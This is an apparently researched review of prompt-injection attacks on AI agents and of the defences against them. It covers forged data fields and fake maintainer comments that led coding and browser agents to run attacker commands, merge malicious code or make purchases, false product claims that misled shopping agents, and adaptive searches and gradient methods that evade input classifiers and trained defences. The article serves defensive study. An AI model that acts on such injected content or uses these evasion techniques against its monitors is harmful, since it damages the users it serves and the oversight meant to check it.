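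An inexact imitation could still succeed. With GPT-5.2 as the target, JSON attacks succeeded in 41.8 per cent of cases with escaped quotation marks, 43.3 per cent with curly ones and 38.8 per cent with dollar signs instead of quotation marks. Exactness mattered more on web pages, where the real characters succeeded every time and various substitutes succeeded in 20 to 53.3 per cent of cases. When the false fields did not form a complete record, the success rate on JSON fell to between 11.8 and 20 per cent.

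All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. The test set is too small to rank models whose rates differ by only a few points. But the result held across models from more than one company and across more than one punctuation trick, so a simple fix is unlikely.

### Demonstrations on released agents

Choi and colleagues then attacked products that people use, starting with the web agents Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. Such an agent summarises a page for the model, numbers each button or link, and keeps a private map from the numbers to the real elements. The researchers planted a product review that resembled the entry for a harmless button but carried the number of the page's purchase button. While summarising reviews, the model issued a command to click the harmless button to read more. The agent looked up the number and bought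 the product.

The second attack targeted the coding agents Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google. A developer asks the agent to apply a fix that a project's maintainer has recommended in a GitHub discussion. In ordinary use, the agents generally refused to run commands suggested by outsiders, whom they identified by the author field. The researchers posted a single comment containing text that looked like a second comment from a maintainer. The agents accepted the false author and ran the attacker's command on the developer's machine.

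In the third attack, the researchers proposed a malicious change to a project's code and put a forged record of a tool call in the change's description. The record appeared to show that the agent had already fetched the new code, and that it was harmless. The same three coding agents reviewed the forgery and merged the real change. This attack is broader than the others because a forged tool call can contain any result the attacker chooses.

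Most of these agents asked for approval first, which did not help much. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click on the site but did not name the button. Claude Code described the command as the maintainer's suggestion because the model had misidentified its source. A developer could detect the malicious change by reading the code separately, but developers use the agent to avoid that work.

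The attacker needs to know the agent's format, which he can see in the agent's output, read in open-source code or recover by analysing a program on his own machine. When a company's servers produce the format, he has to persuade the model to reveal it, which may fail. According to The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026), Choi said his team had persuaded GPT, Claude and Gemini to reveal their formats. He added that a company's larger and smaller models tend to share a format, so an attacker can extract it from the weaker one.

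The researchers informed all the vendors before publishing the study in July 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied. Choi told The Hacker News that the three companies had confirmed the attack, but that nobody had told his team of any fix, released or planned. Nobody had publicly reported the attack being used outside research.

### What the defences stopped, and at what price

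OpenAI's browser ChatGPT Atlas resisted the false button. It gives page elements random identifiers, so the attacker cannot know in advance which one belongs to the purchase button. Choi and colleagues tested the same idea on all six models. On web pages, they replaced the numbers with six random characters. In JSON, they added a random tag to each field name and told the model to trust only fields with the right tag. For comparison, they tried sanitisation, which deletes quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. In the JSON tests with random tags, the attacker did not try to guess the tag.

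| Model | JSON, no defence | JSON, random tags | JSON, sanitised | Web, no defence | Web, attacker has the right identifier | Web, sanitised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 73.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 60.0 | 93.3 | 26.7 |
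| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 33.3 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 18.3 |

On web pages, random identifiers reduced the rate to zero for every model unless the attacker had the right one. In that case, four of the six models accepted the forgery more often than they had accepted a plain number. In JSON, the rate stayed at or below 3 per cent even when the attack used the correct tag, so the tag's secrecy cannot explain the result. Perhaps the warning in the prompt or the strange field names made the models less likely to accept the forgery.

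Random tags left accuracy on ordinary questions almost unchanged for most models, though Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 81.2 to 74.1 per cent on JSON. Sanitisation reduced accuracy much more, to about 70 per cent on JSON and to between 67.2 and 80.6 per cent on web pages, because legitimate text also contains quotation marks and brackets, for example in links and file paths.

The researchers also added 108 forged-data attacks to AgentDojo and tried them on a GPT-5.2 agent with various defences. Instruction injections succeeded in at most 0.7 per cent of cases under every defence. Forged data did much better:

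| Defence | How it works | Success rate of forged data |
|---|---|---|
| None added | The model's own training only | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | An input classifier looks for injections | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A second model judges whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | The agent plans first, and separate agents carry out the steps | 40.7% |
| Random tags | Field names carry a secret tag | 28.7% |
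| CaMeL without policies | The model that chooses tool calls never reads raw untrusted text | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with policies | Provenance labels also restrict the use of data | 23.1% |
| Progent | An action gate restricts tool calls | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict version | The labels also follow indirect influence | 0% |

The classifier detected 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the forgeries, which contain nothing that looks like an instruction. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 attacks because the agent was still doing what the user had asked. It referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the right reason for only one. Progent helped where its policy restricted the value the attacker had falsified.

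Random tags were less effective here than in the simpler test. The attacks that still succeeded added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction in a history that it had to add up. The model included the item even though its field names carried the wrong tag. A program that added up only the parsed transactions would have left out the false one.

The strict version of CaMeL stopped every attack, but its agent completed only 36.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.3 per cent with random tags, 81.4 per cent with Progent and 86.5 per cent with no defence. Choi and colleagues traced some of the ordinary CaMeL version's failures to a programming error that lost the labels, so a corrected version might do better. The test covers one model and a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who concentrated on false list items would probably get past the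 random tags more than 28.7 per cent of the time.

### When code reads the message

In the demonstrations, ordinary software had the correct information, and only the model misread it. GitHub's reply listed the comment's true author, and the web agent's map linked the number to the purchase button. A format check is therefore much more useful when code acts on the result.

For the coding task, the harness could select the maintainers' comments by the parsed author field and pass only those to the model. An outsider's comment would never reach the model, whatever punctuation it contained. A web agent could require the model to give the name of the button it wants as well as its number. The name would not match the element, so the harness would refuse the click. The first rule does not help when the task requires the model to read what outsiders wrote, and neither rule checks whether a real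 maintainer's advice is sound.

SIEVE extends this kind of check to the origin of each value. Before the agent reads any outside content, the system uses the user's request to build a graph of the expected tool calls. For each parameter, the graph records one of three sources: a constant from the request, such as a transfer amount of 50 dollars; a named field in an earlier tool call's result; or an earlier result that determines the value in a way nobody can specify beforehand. Code can verify the first two by comparing values, and a call whose values all match goes ahead without another model judging it.

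The typed check is not enough for the third source. Liang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to pay a bill. The document contains the real payee's account, along with an injected demand to pay a service fee to another account. Both payments use the same tool, in the same order, with values from the same document. If the document is free text, it has no field for the code to compare, so SIEVE refers the payment to a second model, which scores it so that the system can approve it, block it or ask the user.

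## Experiments on source checks: signed messages and verified senders

A comparison like SIEVE's is only as reliable as the record it uses. When agents pass records and orders to one another, the receiver needs to know who sent each message and whether anyone changed it on the way. A digital signature lets the receiver check both by calculation, so an attacker cannot forge one with clever wording.

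### What a valid signature proves

To sign messages, a sender generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The sender's software computes a hash of each message, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character changes, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The receiver's software hashes the message that arrived and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that hash. If an attacker has changed the account number in a payment order, the test fails, and the attacker cannot sign the altered order without the private key.

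A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. As with the order based on the poisoned invoice, the text may still be false and the signer may lack the authority to send it. An attacker can also record a signed order and resend it with its signature still valid, so systems add a sequence number or a nonce (a number valid only once) and reject repeats. Even a verified name can mislead because it can pass to a new owner, as happened with an allow-listed domain whose registration had expired.

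Signatures are still well worth using within those limits because they stop outsiders from sending orders in the orchestrator's name or changing genuine ones in transit. After an incident, signed logs also help investigators trace a bad payment to the agent that ordered it and the document that agent had just read. Ordinary code checks the signature, so text inside a message cannot imitate a successful result. Forged author fields, by contrast, fooled the coding agents that Choi and colleagues attacked.

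### Signing prompts and memory

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, extend signing from single messages to the whole chain of prompts in an agent's work. The user's request is the root prompt. An agent that turns "analyse quarterly sales data" into a narrower request, such as extracting revenue from one report, creates a derived prompt. Each prompt has the form

*P* = (text, id, parent, policy, σ), with σ = Sign(*H*(text ‖ id ‖ parent ‖ policy ‖ metadata), *K*),

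where *H* is the hash function, ‖ joins pieces of text, *K* is the agent's private key and the policy lists what the prompt may lead to. A derived prompt also carries the text and signature of its parent and of the root, so a receiver can compare any request with what the user originally asked.

The policy can only become stricter along the chain. Let *A* be the resources that the parent prompt allows and *D* those it denies, and let the subscripts *t* and *o* mark the lists set by the tool and the organisation. The derived prompt gets

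*A*′ = *A* ∩ *A*ₜ ∩ *A*ₒ and *D*′ = *D* ∪ *D*ₜ ∪ *D*ₒ.

A resource is accessible only if it appears on every list of allowed resources and on no list of denied ones. If the user's prompt denies access to credential files, no sequence of derived prompts can restore that access.

This follows from the set operations only if the agent cannot rewrite its own policy. Rajagopalan and Rao argue that the parents' signatures would expose an agent that granted itself more permissions. However, the enforcement algorithm in their paper verifies only the calling agent's signature and takes the policy from that agent's request. A hijacked agent could therefore attach a wider policy, although the tool's and the organisation's limits would still apply.

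A hash chain protects the agent's stored history. After each tool call, the system computes

*H*ₙ₊₁ = SHA256(*H*ₙ ‖ σ ‖ result),

where SHA256 is a standard hash function, σ is the signature on the request and the result is the tool's output. Each value depends on the one before it. If somebody later inserts a line stating that the user is an administrator, every hash from that point on comes out differently. The system can also store attestations, signed records that a step has finished, and refuse to release customer data, for example, until a record shows that an earlier step anonymised it.

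The chain detects only changes made outside the recorded process. Suppose the agent opens an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. The file tool returns the invoice unaltered and signs the result, and the system adds it to the chain. Every hash is valid, even though the account number is false. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem on shared research computers, where a hijacked agent still has its user's valid credentials and file permissions, so it passes both authentication and authorisation.

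Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected every attack in six categories with no false positives, but they do not give the number of attacks. Rajagopalan works for the company whose platform the system extends. Their worked examples suggest that much of the protection comes from the user's policy. In one, a document contains an instruction to search for a file of credentials, and the system blocks the search because the policy denies files with "credential" in the name. The signature helps only by preventing the agent from dropping that rule. Against reworded attacks, the system uses a second model to score how far a request has drifted from the root prompt, which requires judging meaning. Rajagopalan and Rao concede that their signatures and hash chains "do not verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions".

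*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), an industry framework, proposes a simpler source check. It wraps each user request and tool result in tags that carry a hash of the content, its origin and other metadata. An application can reject text whose hash no longer matches and keep the rest as a record for auditors. This stops tampering only if the hash also depends on a secret key. Otherwise, whoever changes the text can compute a new hash.

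A2AS reports no measurements, but its examples show that the hash does little against injection. In one, an email tool returns a week's messages inside correctly tagged text, and one message contains an injected instruction. The model ignores the instruction because a warning elsewhere in its context says to distrust external content. In another, an invoice replaces a supplier's bank account with the attacker's. The hashes only let investigators reconstruct what happened. Stopping the payment requires other controls, such as a read-only restriction that prevents the agent from scheduling or approving payments, or a rule that a person must confirm bank details.

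### Six agents and fourteen attacks

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured what signing adds to a working system. They built a team of six agents to analyse companies' financial filings. An orchestrator assigned work to the others, which retrieved documents, ran code, analysed the results, checked compliance and wrote the output. They tried 14 types of attack with 50 payloads each and counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role. They ran the system on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest success rate among the three.

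The attacks fall into four groups. Direct injection comes through the user's request, and tool-output injection comes through documents, software responses or tool descriptions. Inter-agent injection comes through messages between agents, which might imitate a system message or contain so much text that the receiver's own instructions drop out of its context window. Cascading attacks exploit the orchestrator, which might send work to the wrong agent or merge a corrupted result into the final report.

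At the start, the agents had only system prompts telling them to reject unauthorised requests. Paul and Nandy then added four defences, first separately and then together:

- Signing attaches a signature to each message between agents, along with a record of its origin and earlier contributors. Receivers quarantine unsigned messages.
- Sanitisation checks each message against a schema, limits its length and runs a classifier that looks for instructions.
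- Role permissions restrict each agent to the tools its job requires.
- Anomaly detection compares the traffic between agents with the expected pattern.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Defence | Direct | Tool outputs | Between agents | Cascading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 |
| Signing | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 |
| Sanitisation | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 |
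| Role permissions | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 |
| Anomaly detection | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 |
| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

Signing made no difference to direct or tool-output injection. This is expected from its design, because the attacker's text comes from a real user or tool and reaches the model before any agent signs anything.

The fall from 31 to 2.8 per cent between agents is harder to explain. Paul and Nandy attribute it to signatures, which injected instructions cannot forge. But in one of their attacks, a compromised agent puts malicious instructions in its own output, and it would sign that output with its own key, producing a valid signature. The record of earlier contributors could help if receivers rejected anything derived from an untrusted document, but the rule Paul and Nandy describe quarantines only unsigned messages. Perhaps the test placed its payloads in the channel without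 valid signatures, in which case it measured protection against outsiders.

The arithmetic raises further doubts. Paul and Nandy credit signing with preventing three of the four inter-agent attacks. The fourth, the flood of text, succeeded in 28 per cent of attempts without signing. If signing stopped the other three completely and did not affect the flood, the average would be 7 per cent. Four attacks with 50 payloads each make 200 attempts, and 2.8 per cent of 200 is 5.6, so the 2.8 per cent must come from some averaging that the study does not describe. Paul and Nandy also report an overall success rate of 4.2 per cent with all four defences. Weighting the last row of the table by the number of attack types in each group gives 3.2 per cent, although the same weighting reproduces their overall starting rate of 31.2 per cent.

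All three models date from 2024. The researchers revised payloads that failed against the system prompts but did not adapt them to the four defences, and they acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better. The unchanged rates of 19 and 43 per cent are the more dependable finding, because the design of the defence explains them. The 2.8 per cent figure is poor evidence of what signing does once an attacker has hijacked an agent that holds a key.

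### What a verified sender may ask

An attacker may not need to hijack anyone if the system accepts him as a sender. In A2A, a protocol agents use to send one another tasks, each receiving agent must decide for itself what a given sender may request. Han (2026) points out in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* that without such limits, anyone with a valid login can put any text into the agent's context. The login proves who he is, and the agent treats his message as legitimate work.

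Han sent malicious tasks, presented as routine maintenance, to three agent programs running five models from Chinese companies. Across 900 attempts, the attacks succeeded 12 per cent of the time against Hermes, 24 per cent against OpenClaw and 45 per cent against Claude Code. The programs labelled the messages differently. Hermes put a warning before each one that it was untrusted external input and that the model should not follow instructions inside it. OpenClaw added only a note that the message had come through A2A. Claude Code, which has no built-in A2A support, added nothing.

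Han tested whether the label mattered by changing it while keeping the attack and the model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same. With the original warning, Hermes refused all 20 attempts. With a neutral label, 60 per cent of attempts succeeded. Warnings also worked on text that arrived by other routes. A malicious tool already installed in Hermes succeeded in 95 per cent of runs, and a warning on the tool's description reduced that to zero. After Han planted a memory of an earlier successful attack, 35 per cent of new attempts succeeded. When the memory carried a warning, Hermes again refused every time.

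The experiment cannot separate the effect of naming the source from the effect of the instructions in the warning. The neutral label also described the message as routine, which may have made the model less cautious. Han chose a combination of attack and model on which the three programs differed greatly, so the average effect is probably smaller. Twenty refusals in twenty runs are compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 16 per cent. The attacker also did not adapt to the labels. Still, knowing the source of a message was useful here because the program treated it as a reason for distrust. Han did not test admission control, which would let each sender request only certain kinds of task.

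### Three signatures on every purchase

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, studied a system in which every signature can be genuine and the purchase still wrong. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, lets agents shop and pay for people. It requires three mandates, which are signed records of what someone has authorised:

1. In the intent mandate, the user signs a description of what he wants, such as a particular running shoe in size 10, and names the shopping agent that may act on it.
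2. The shopping agent collects offers from merchants' agents and assembles a cart, which the chosen merchant signs as the cart mandate.
3. The user's wallet service signs the payment mandate, which authorises payment for that cart with a particular card.

Anyone in the chain can verify that nobody altered the order, but no mandate records why the agent chose the product. AP2's security document says that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and tells developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. AP2 relies on constraints in the mandates, such as a price limit or a list of permitted payees, to limit the damage. However, the sample agent that Louck and colleagues attacked, which handles purchases that a user confirms, leaves the constraints empty, and the software finds no violation in an empty list.

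Their attacker is a merchant whom the marketplace has admitted. He has his own valid identity and writes his own product descriptions, while the user, the shopping agent and the wallet service are honest. The study tests three attacks:

- Vault Whisper tells the agent to look up another customer's payment methods. The wallet service accepts whatever email address the agent supplies and returns the other customer's card label. No mandate covers the lookup because the cart does not exist yet.
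- Branded Whisper tells the agent to change the cart, for example by adding an item, raising a price or paying a different merchant.
- Selection Whisper contains no instruction. It claims, for instance, that the cheaper product has been discontinued and that a dearer one is its successor.

Vault Whisper succeeded in 90 per cent of 50 scenarios and Branded Whisper in 56 per cent of 50. Both were tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample agent's default model. Selection Whisper succeeded in 73.3 per cent of 90 scenarios on its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but in 23.3 per cent on the older model.

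The researchers improved the wording over three rounds, and the rates for Vault Whisper and Branded Whisper come from the last. Vault Whisper started at 32 per cent and Branded Whisper at 14, with the same model and scoring. The 90 per cent rate also reflects an ordinary security flaw. Louck and colleagues note that the wallet service could prevent the leak by looking up only the account that belongs to the current session. They reported the leak to the protocol's vendor, which accepted it as a bug of moderate severity.

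### Why a false fact works without an instruction

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in product descriptions, where they don't belong, but a shopping agent needs the statements about stock to do its job well. Selection Whisper leaves the user's goal unchanged and gives the agent a false reason to think that the more expensive product serves that goal better. Signatures can't reveal this, because the merchant did write the description and the cart contains a displayed product at its displayed price.

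Louck and colleagues compared an instruction to promote a product with a factual claim that had the same aim. Recent Claude Opus models followed the instruction in 3.3 to 4.4 per cent of 90 scenarios, while two Grok models followed it in over half. The factual claim succeeded in 71.8 per cent of trials across 27 models from six organisations. The two tests used different scenarios, so the results suggest that the claim works more often but don't measure the difference precisely. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction worked in 7 of 90 cases and the claim in 9 of 32.

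Selection Whisper's success rate ranged from 23.3 to 73.3 per cent across 17 Google models, and was 41.1 per cent on GPT-5.5 and 1.2 per cent on Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 checked availability with the merchant, declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand or proposed another product, which shows that a model can treat a merchant's claim as something to verify.

A model's capability did not predict its resistance to the attack. The attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 61.9 per cent of cases once the limit on the length of its answers was raised. Under the lower limit, the model had appeared immune because its answers were cut off before they named a product. An organisation that runs a payment protocol cannot choose the models its partners use, so Claude Opus 5's resistance does not protect the protocol as a whole.

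The attack also worked outside AP2. One false sentence led agents to choose the more expensive product in 30 of 30 trials on uAgents, an open framework for autonomous agents, and in 29 of 30 on CoralOS, which coordinates agents in a marketplace. Without the sentence, neither system chose that product in any of 30 trials.

Google's consumer assistant rejected the false claim about stock in all eight trials when a user pasted it into the chat. When the assistant fetched the same sentence from a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials, compared with none of 12 when the page lacked the sentence. The protection covered text from the user but not text from a stranger's website, where such a claim is more likely to appear. The samples are too small to give exact rates, but the difference is clear.

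### Checking the purchase against recorded facts

Louck and colleagues built a defence called A-VIP, which compares the transaction with facts recorded elsewhere. For the credential lookup, the agent supplies only its session number, not the customer's email address. The wallet service identifies the user from the login and returns a token that works once, for a short time, for one cart and one merchant. An automated, exhaustive check of a small model of the protocol, with three users and two sessions, found no way for one customer's card label to leak to another. The model assumed that the wallet service was honest.

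For the cart, A-VIP keeps a snapshot of each product and price as the merchant displayed them. Ordinary code then checks that every line in the cart matches the snapshot, that the quantity does not exceed the user's request, that the lines add up to the total, and that the payment goes to the merchant who showed the product. Ordinary code must also take the snapshot, because a hijacked model could write a false one to match the cart.

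These checks rejected all seven kinds of altered cart in the study. Louck and colleagues report no false positives, based partly on a test in which the checks rejected none of 68 carts that matched their listings, and partly on the argument that an honest cart matches its listing by definition. That argument holds only if discounts, taxes and shipping appear as separate lines. The study did not test the defence on a real marketplace.

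AP2's own constraints also helped when filled in. In tests on recorded outcomes, a list of permitted payees rejected all 634 redirected payments, and a price ceiling rejected all 534 inflated prices. The ceiling accepted all 597 carts with an unrequested extra, because the extra left the total unchanged. The snapshot catches these carts because the merchant never displayed the extra.

None of these checks can stop Selection Whisper. The 68 carts that matched their listings came from successful Selection attacks. A-VIP can only flag such a purchase by asking the user to confirm it, which it does when the user has not set a budget and the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request. This rule necessarily flagged all 68 carts because each promoted product cost more than the alternative. A-VIP also asked for confirmation on all 16 legitimate requests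 for a premium product that stated no budget, but on none of the 8 that stated one.

Louck and colleagues say that a budget removes needless questions without weakening the protection, but the rule as they describe it treats a budget as approval for anything within it. A user who allows 150 dollars for shoes that cost 90 dollars would get no warning if a false claim led the agent to a 140-dollar pair. The rule also fails to catch a promoted product that is the cheapest on offer, and it does not protect users who confirm without reading.

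A-VIP has one component that reads the merchant's text, a scanner for suspicious instructions. It wrongly blocked 12 per cent of 50 harmless texts that the researchers designed to be difficult. The researchers then had two language models rewrite malicious instructions, see the scanner's verdict and try again. The rewritten text got past the scanner in 17 per cent of cases for Vault Whisper and 79 per cent for Branded Whisper.

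## Adaptive attacks on input classifiers and trained resistance

An input classifier is a model that reads incoming text and labels it as an attack or as harmless before the agent sees it. The scanner in A-VIP is one example. It blocked some harmless product descriptions and let many rewritten attacks through. Classifiers are popular because a developer can add one without changing the agent. The main alternative is trained resistance, which means training the agent's own model to ignore injected instructions, as in StruQ, SecAlign and the instruction hierarchy. Both approaches often look strong in static tests but do much worse in adaptive ones.

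### How a classifier decides

Developers build a classifier by training a small language model on texts labelled as attacks or harmless, so that it gives attacks high scores and harmless texts low ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard, which has 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and is small enough to run on everything an agent reads. It is designed to detect jailbreaks, in which a user tries to override the model's safety rules, and injections in third-party text. Meta tested it on texts like those in its training data and on less familiar ones, because a classifier may recognise only what resembles its training examples. Google's Model Armor does a similar job, but it is proprietary, so outsiders can see its outputs but not how it produces them.

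The classifier gives each text *x* a score *s*(*x*) and flags the text if the score reaches a threshold τ. With a lower threshold, the classifier catches more attacks but also flags more harmless texts. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of attacks that it misses.

Developers often report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) show why this can mislead in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*. On a benchmark of seven language tasks, the first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.92 and missed no attacks, but it also flagged 89 per cent of the harmless texts. Attention Tracker, which looks inside a model for signs that its attention has moved from the user's instruction to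 an injected one, had a perfect AUC on a set of multiple-choice questions. It still missed 69 per cent of the attacks because its threshold did not fall between the attacks' scores and those of the harmless texts.

### The price of a false alarm

Even a good threshold causes trouble when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 emails a month, of which 20 contain injections, and its classifier catches 90 per cent of attacks and flags 1 per cent of harmless emails. These numbers are invented. The classifier then catches 18 attacks and flags about 1,000 harmless emails. The chance that a flagged email is really an attack is

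*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = (0.0002 × 0.9) / (0.0002 × 0.9 + 0.9998 × 0.01) ≈ 1.8 per cent,

where *p* is the share of emails that contain an attack, *t* the share of attacks caught and *f* the false positive rate.

If a person takes three minutes to check each alert, the company spends about 51 hours a month to find 18 attacks. If nobody checks, about 1,000 genuine emails never reach the agent. The company could raise the threshold until only 100 genuine emails were flagged, but if detection then fell to 60 per cent, eight attacks would reach the agent instead of two.

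False alarms also accumulate within a task. Suppose an agent reads 20 documents, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the system stops the task whenever the classifier flags something, about 18 per cent of such tasks will fail even with no attacker present.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest adaptive test so far. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The defences included prompting methods such as spotlighting, trained models such as StruQ and Meta's SecAlign model, four classifiers, and two systems that rely on a test hidden from the attacker. A few were meant to stop jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. The researchers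 achieved success rates above 90 per cent against most of the defences.

All their attacks repeat a loop of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the most promising attempts and revising them. In the version they used most on agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight candidates per round, and another model rated from 1 to 10 how close each came to the attacker's goal. A program kept the best candidates of different lengths and kinds so that the search would not settle on one idea too early. Against classifiers, the attacker also received the classifier's score and verdict. The search could query the target up to 800 times in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios.

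The table gives the results as percentages. The static attack is AgentDojo's standard injection, and the share of ordinary tasks completed covers the whole benchmark.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: ordinary tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 74.2 | 30 | 100 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 75.3 | 28 | 99 | 47 |
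| User's request repeated | 73.2 | 21 | 95 | 69 |
| Prompt Guard (classifier) | 72.2 | 26 | 94 | 75 |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 58.8 | 28 | 90 | 56 |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 39.2 | 15 | 90 | 81 |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 39.2 | 0 | 71 | 49 |
| MELON (hidden test) | 57.7 | 0 | 89 | 71 |

Prompt Guard stopped few attacks here and had little effect on the agent's ordinary tasks. PIGuard stopped the most attacks but cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent finished by about half. With a less sensitive threshold, PIGuard would probably have stopped fewer attacks and let the agent finish more tasks.

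GPT-5 Mini resisted the search better than Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as most of the added defences. But the static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini under any defence, so a developer who ran only that test would have reported a perfect result. The researchers left out attacker goals that Protect AI's redactions made impossible, so the rise in attack success from 75 to 81 per cent with that classifier does not show that it helped the attacker.

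A rate of 94 per cent means that the search eventually found a text that worked in 94 per cent of scenarios, though most individual texts may have failed. When it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants and 20,000 dollars in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent of them. The comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each scenario and the search ran once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search. Single submissions often failed. With Prompt Guard in place, 23.8 per cent of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with about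 1 per cent against GPT-5 Mini.

### Ways past a classifier

Some attacks disguise the injected text with misspellings, encodings or another language that the agent's model reads better than the small classifier does. This is a practical form of the gap between model and filter in Ball and colleagues' proof.

An attacker can reword a message so that it no longer looks like an attack. Many of the texts that got past the classifiers in the Nasr study presented the attacker's task as a routine step needed to finish the user's own. Ordinary office emails may contain the same kind of sentence, so a classifier that blocked it would block them too. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) found that both versions of Prompt Guard performed close to chance at identifying emails that falsely claimed authority.

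In the third family, a program optimises a string of tokens. Jia and colleagues used a method that takes the model's internal gradients, which indicate how each token affects the output, and swaps tokens to make the attacker's answer more likely. To beat a classifier at the same time, the program can minimise a combined loss

*L* = *L*(evasion) + α *L*(task),

where the first term falls as the text looks more harmless to the classifier, the second falls as the agent's model becomes more likely to carry out the injected task, and α sets the balance between them. Optimising only the tokens that separate the injected task from the genuine data raised Attention Tracker's miss rate from 0 to 66 per cent on the language tasks and from 69 to 100 per cent on the multiple-choice questions. Every text that escaped detection also made the model give the attacker's answer. That model had only 1.5 billion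 parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial one.

The remaining family of attacks targets the way the defence detects injected instructions. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON flags the call as coming from injected text. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76 per cent of scenarios when it used no information about MELON. When it was given MELON's design, it found texts that took effect only in the run with the user's request, and its success rate rose to 95 per cent.

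### Optimised attacks on trained models

Jia and colleagues also attacked StruQ and SecAlign. The developers had reported success rates for optimised strings of 4 per cent against StruQ and zero against SecAlign, but they had mainly tested one injected request, to print a fixed phrase. With more varied requests, the same kind of attack scored 0.80 to 0.88 against StruQ and 0.24 to 0.72 against SecAlign on the two benchmarks. A score of 1 means the model always completed the injected task correctly.

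The researchers then adapted the attack by replacing the reserved tokens, which both defences delete from untrusted data, with others that the model represents similarly. This raised the scores to 1.00 on both benchmarks for StruQ, and to 0.46 and 0.88 for SecAlign. The model accepted these approximate tokens, just as the models tested by Choi and colleagues accepted approximate quotation marks. Both defences also made the underlying model less accurate. Its score on the language tasks fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and to 0.48 with SecAlign.

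The optimised attacks covered only 50 cases on one benchmark and 25 on the other because of their cost. They also need the model's internal values, which the developers of commercial models keep private. Nasr and colleagues report that a typical run takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of 20 tokens. For an agent behind a company's website, a patient person or another language model is a more plausible attacker than an optimisation program of this kind.

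### A contest with an email assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a public contest, run by Microsoft and its partners, in which 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to hijack a simulated email assistant. A participant wrote an email, and a simulated user then asked the assistant to summarise recent messages or answer a question about them. The attack succeeded if the email reached the model, escaped detection and made the assistant send a message with the required content to the required address. At the hardest level, the email also had to make the assistant find a profit forecast in another email and send it out. Microsoft later acknowledged a real flaw of this kind, known as EchoLeak.

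The defences were spotlighting, a Microsoft text classifier called Prompt Shield, a language model acting as judge, and TaskTracker, which checks whether a model's internal state has drifted from the user's task. One version combined all four. The organisers set each classifier's threshold to keep false positives below 5 per cent on their calibration data. In the hypothetical mailbox above, a 5 per cent rate would mean about 5,000 false alarms a month.

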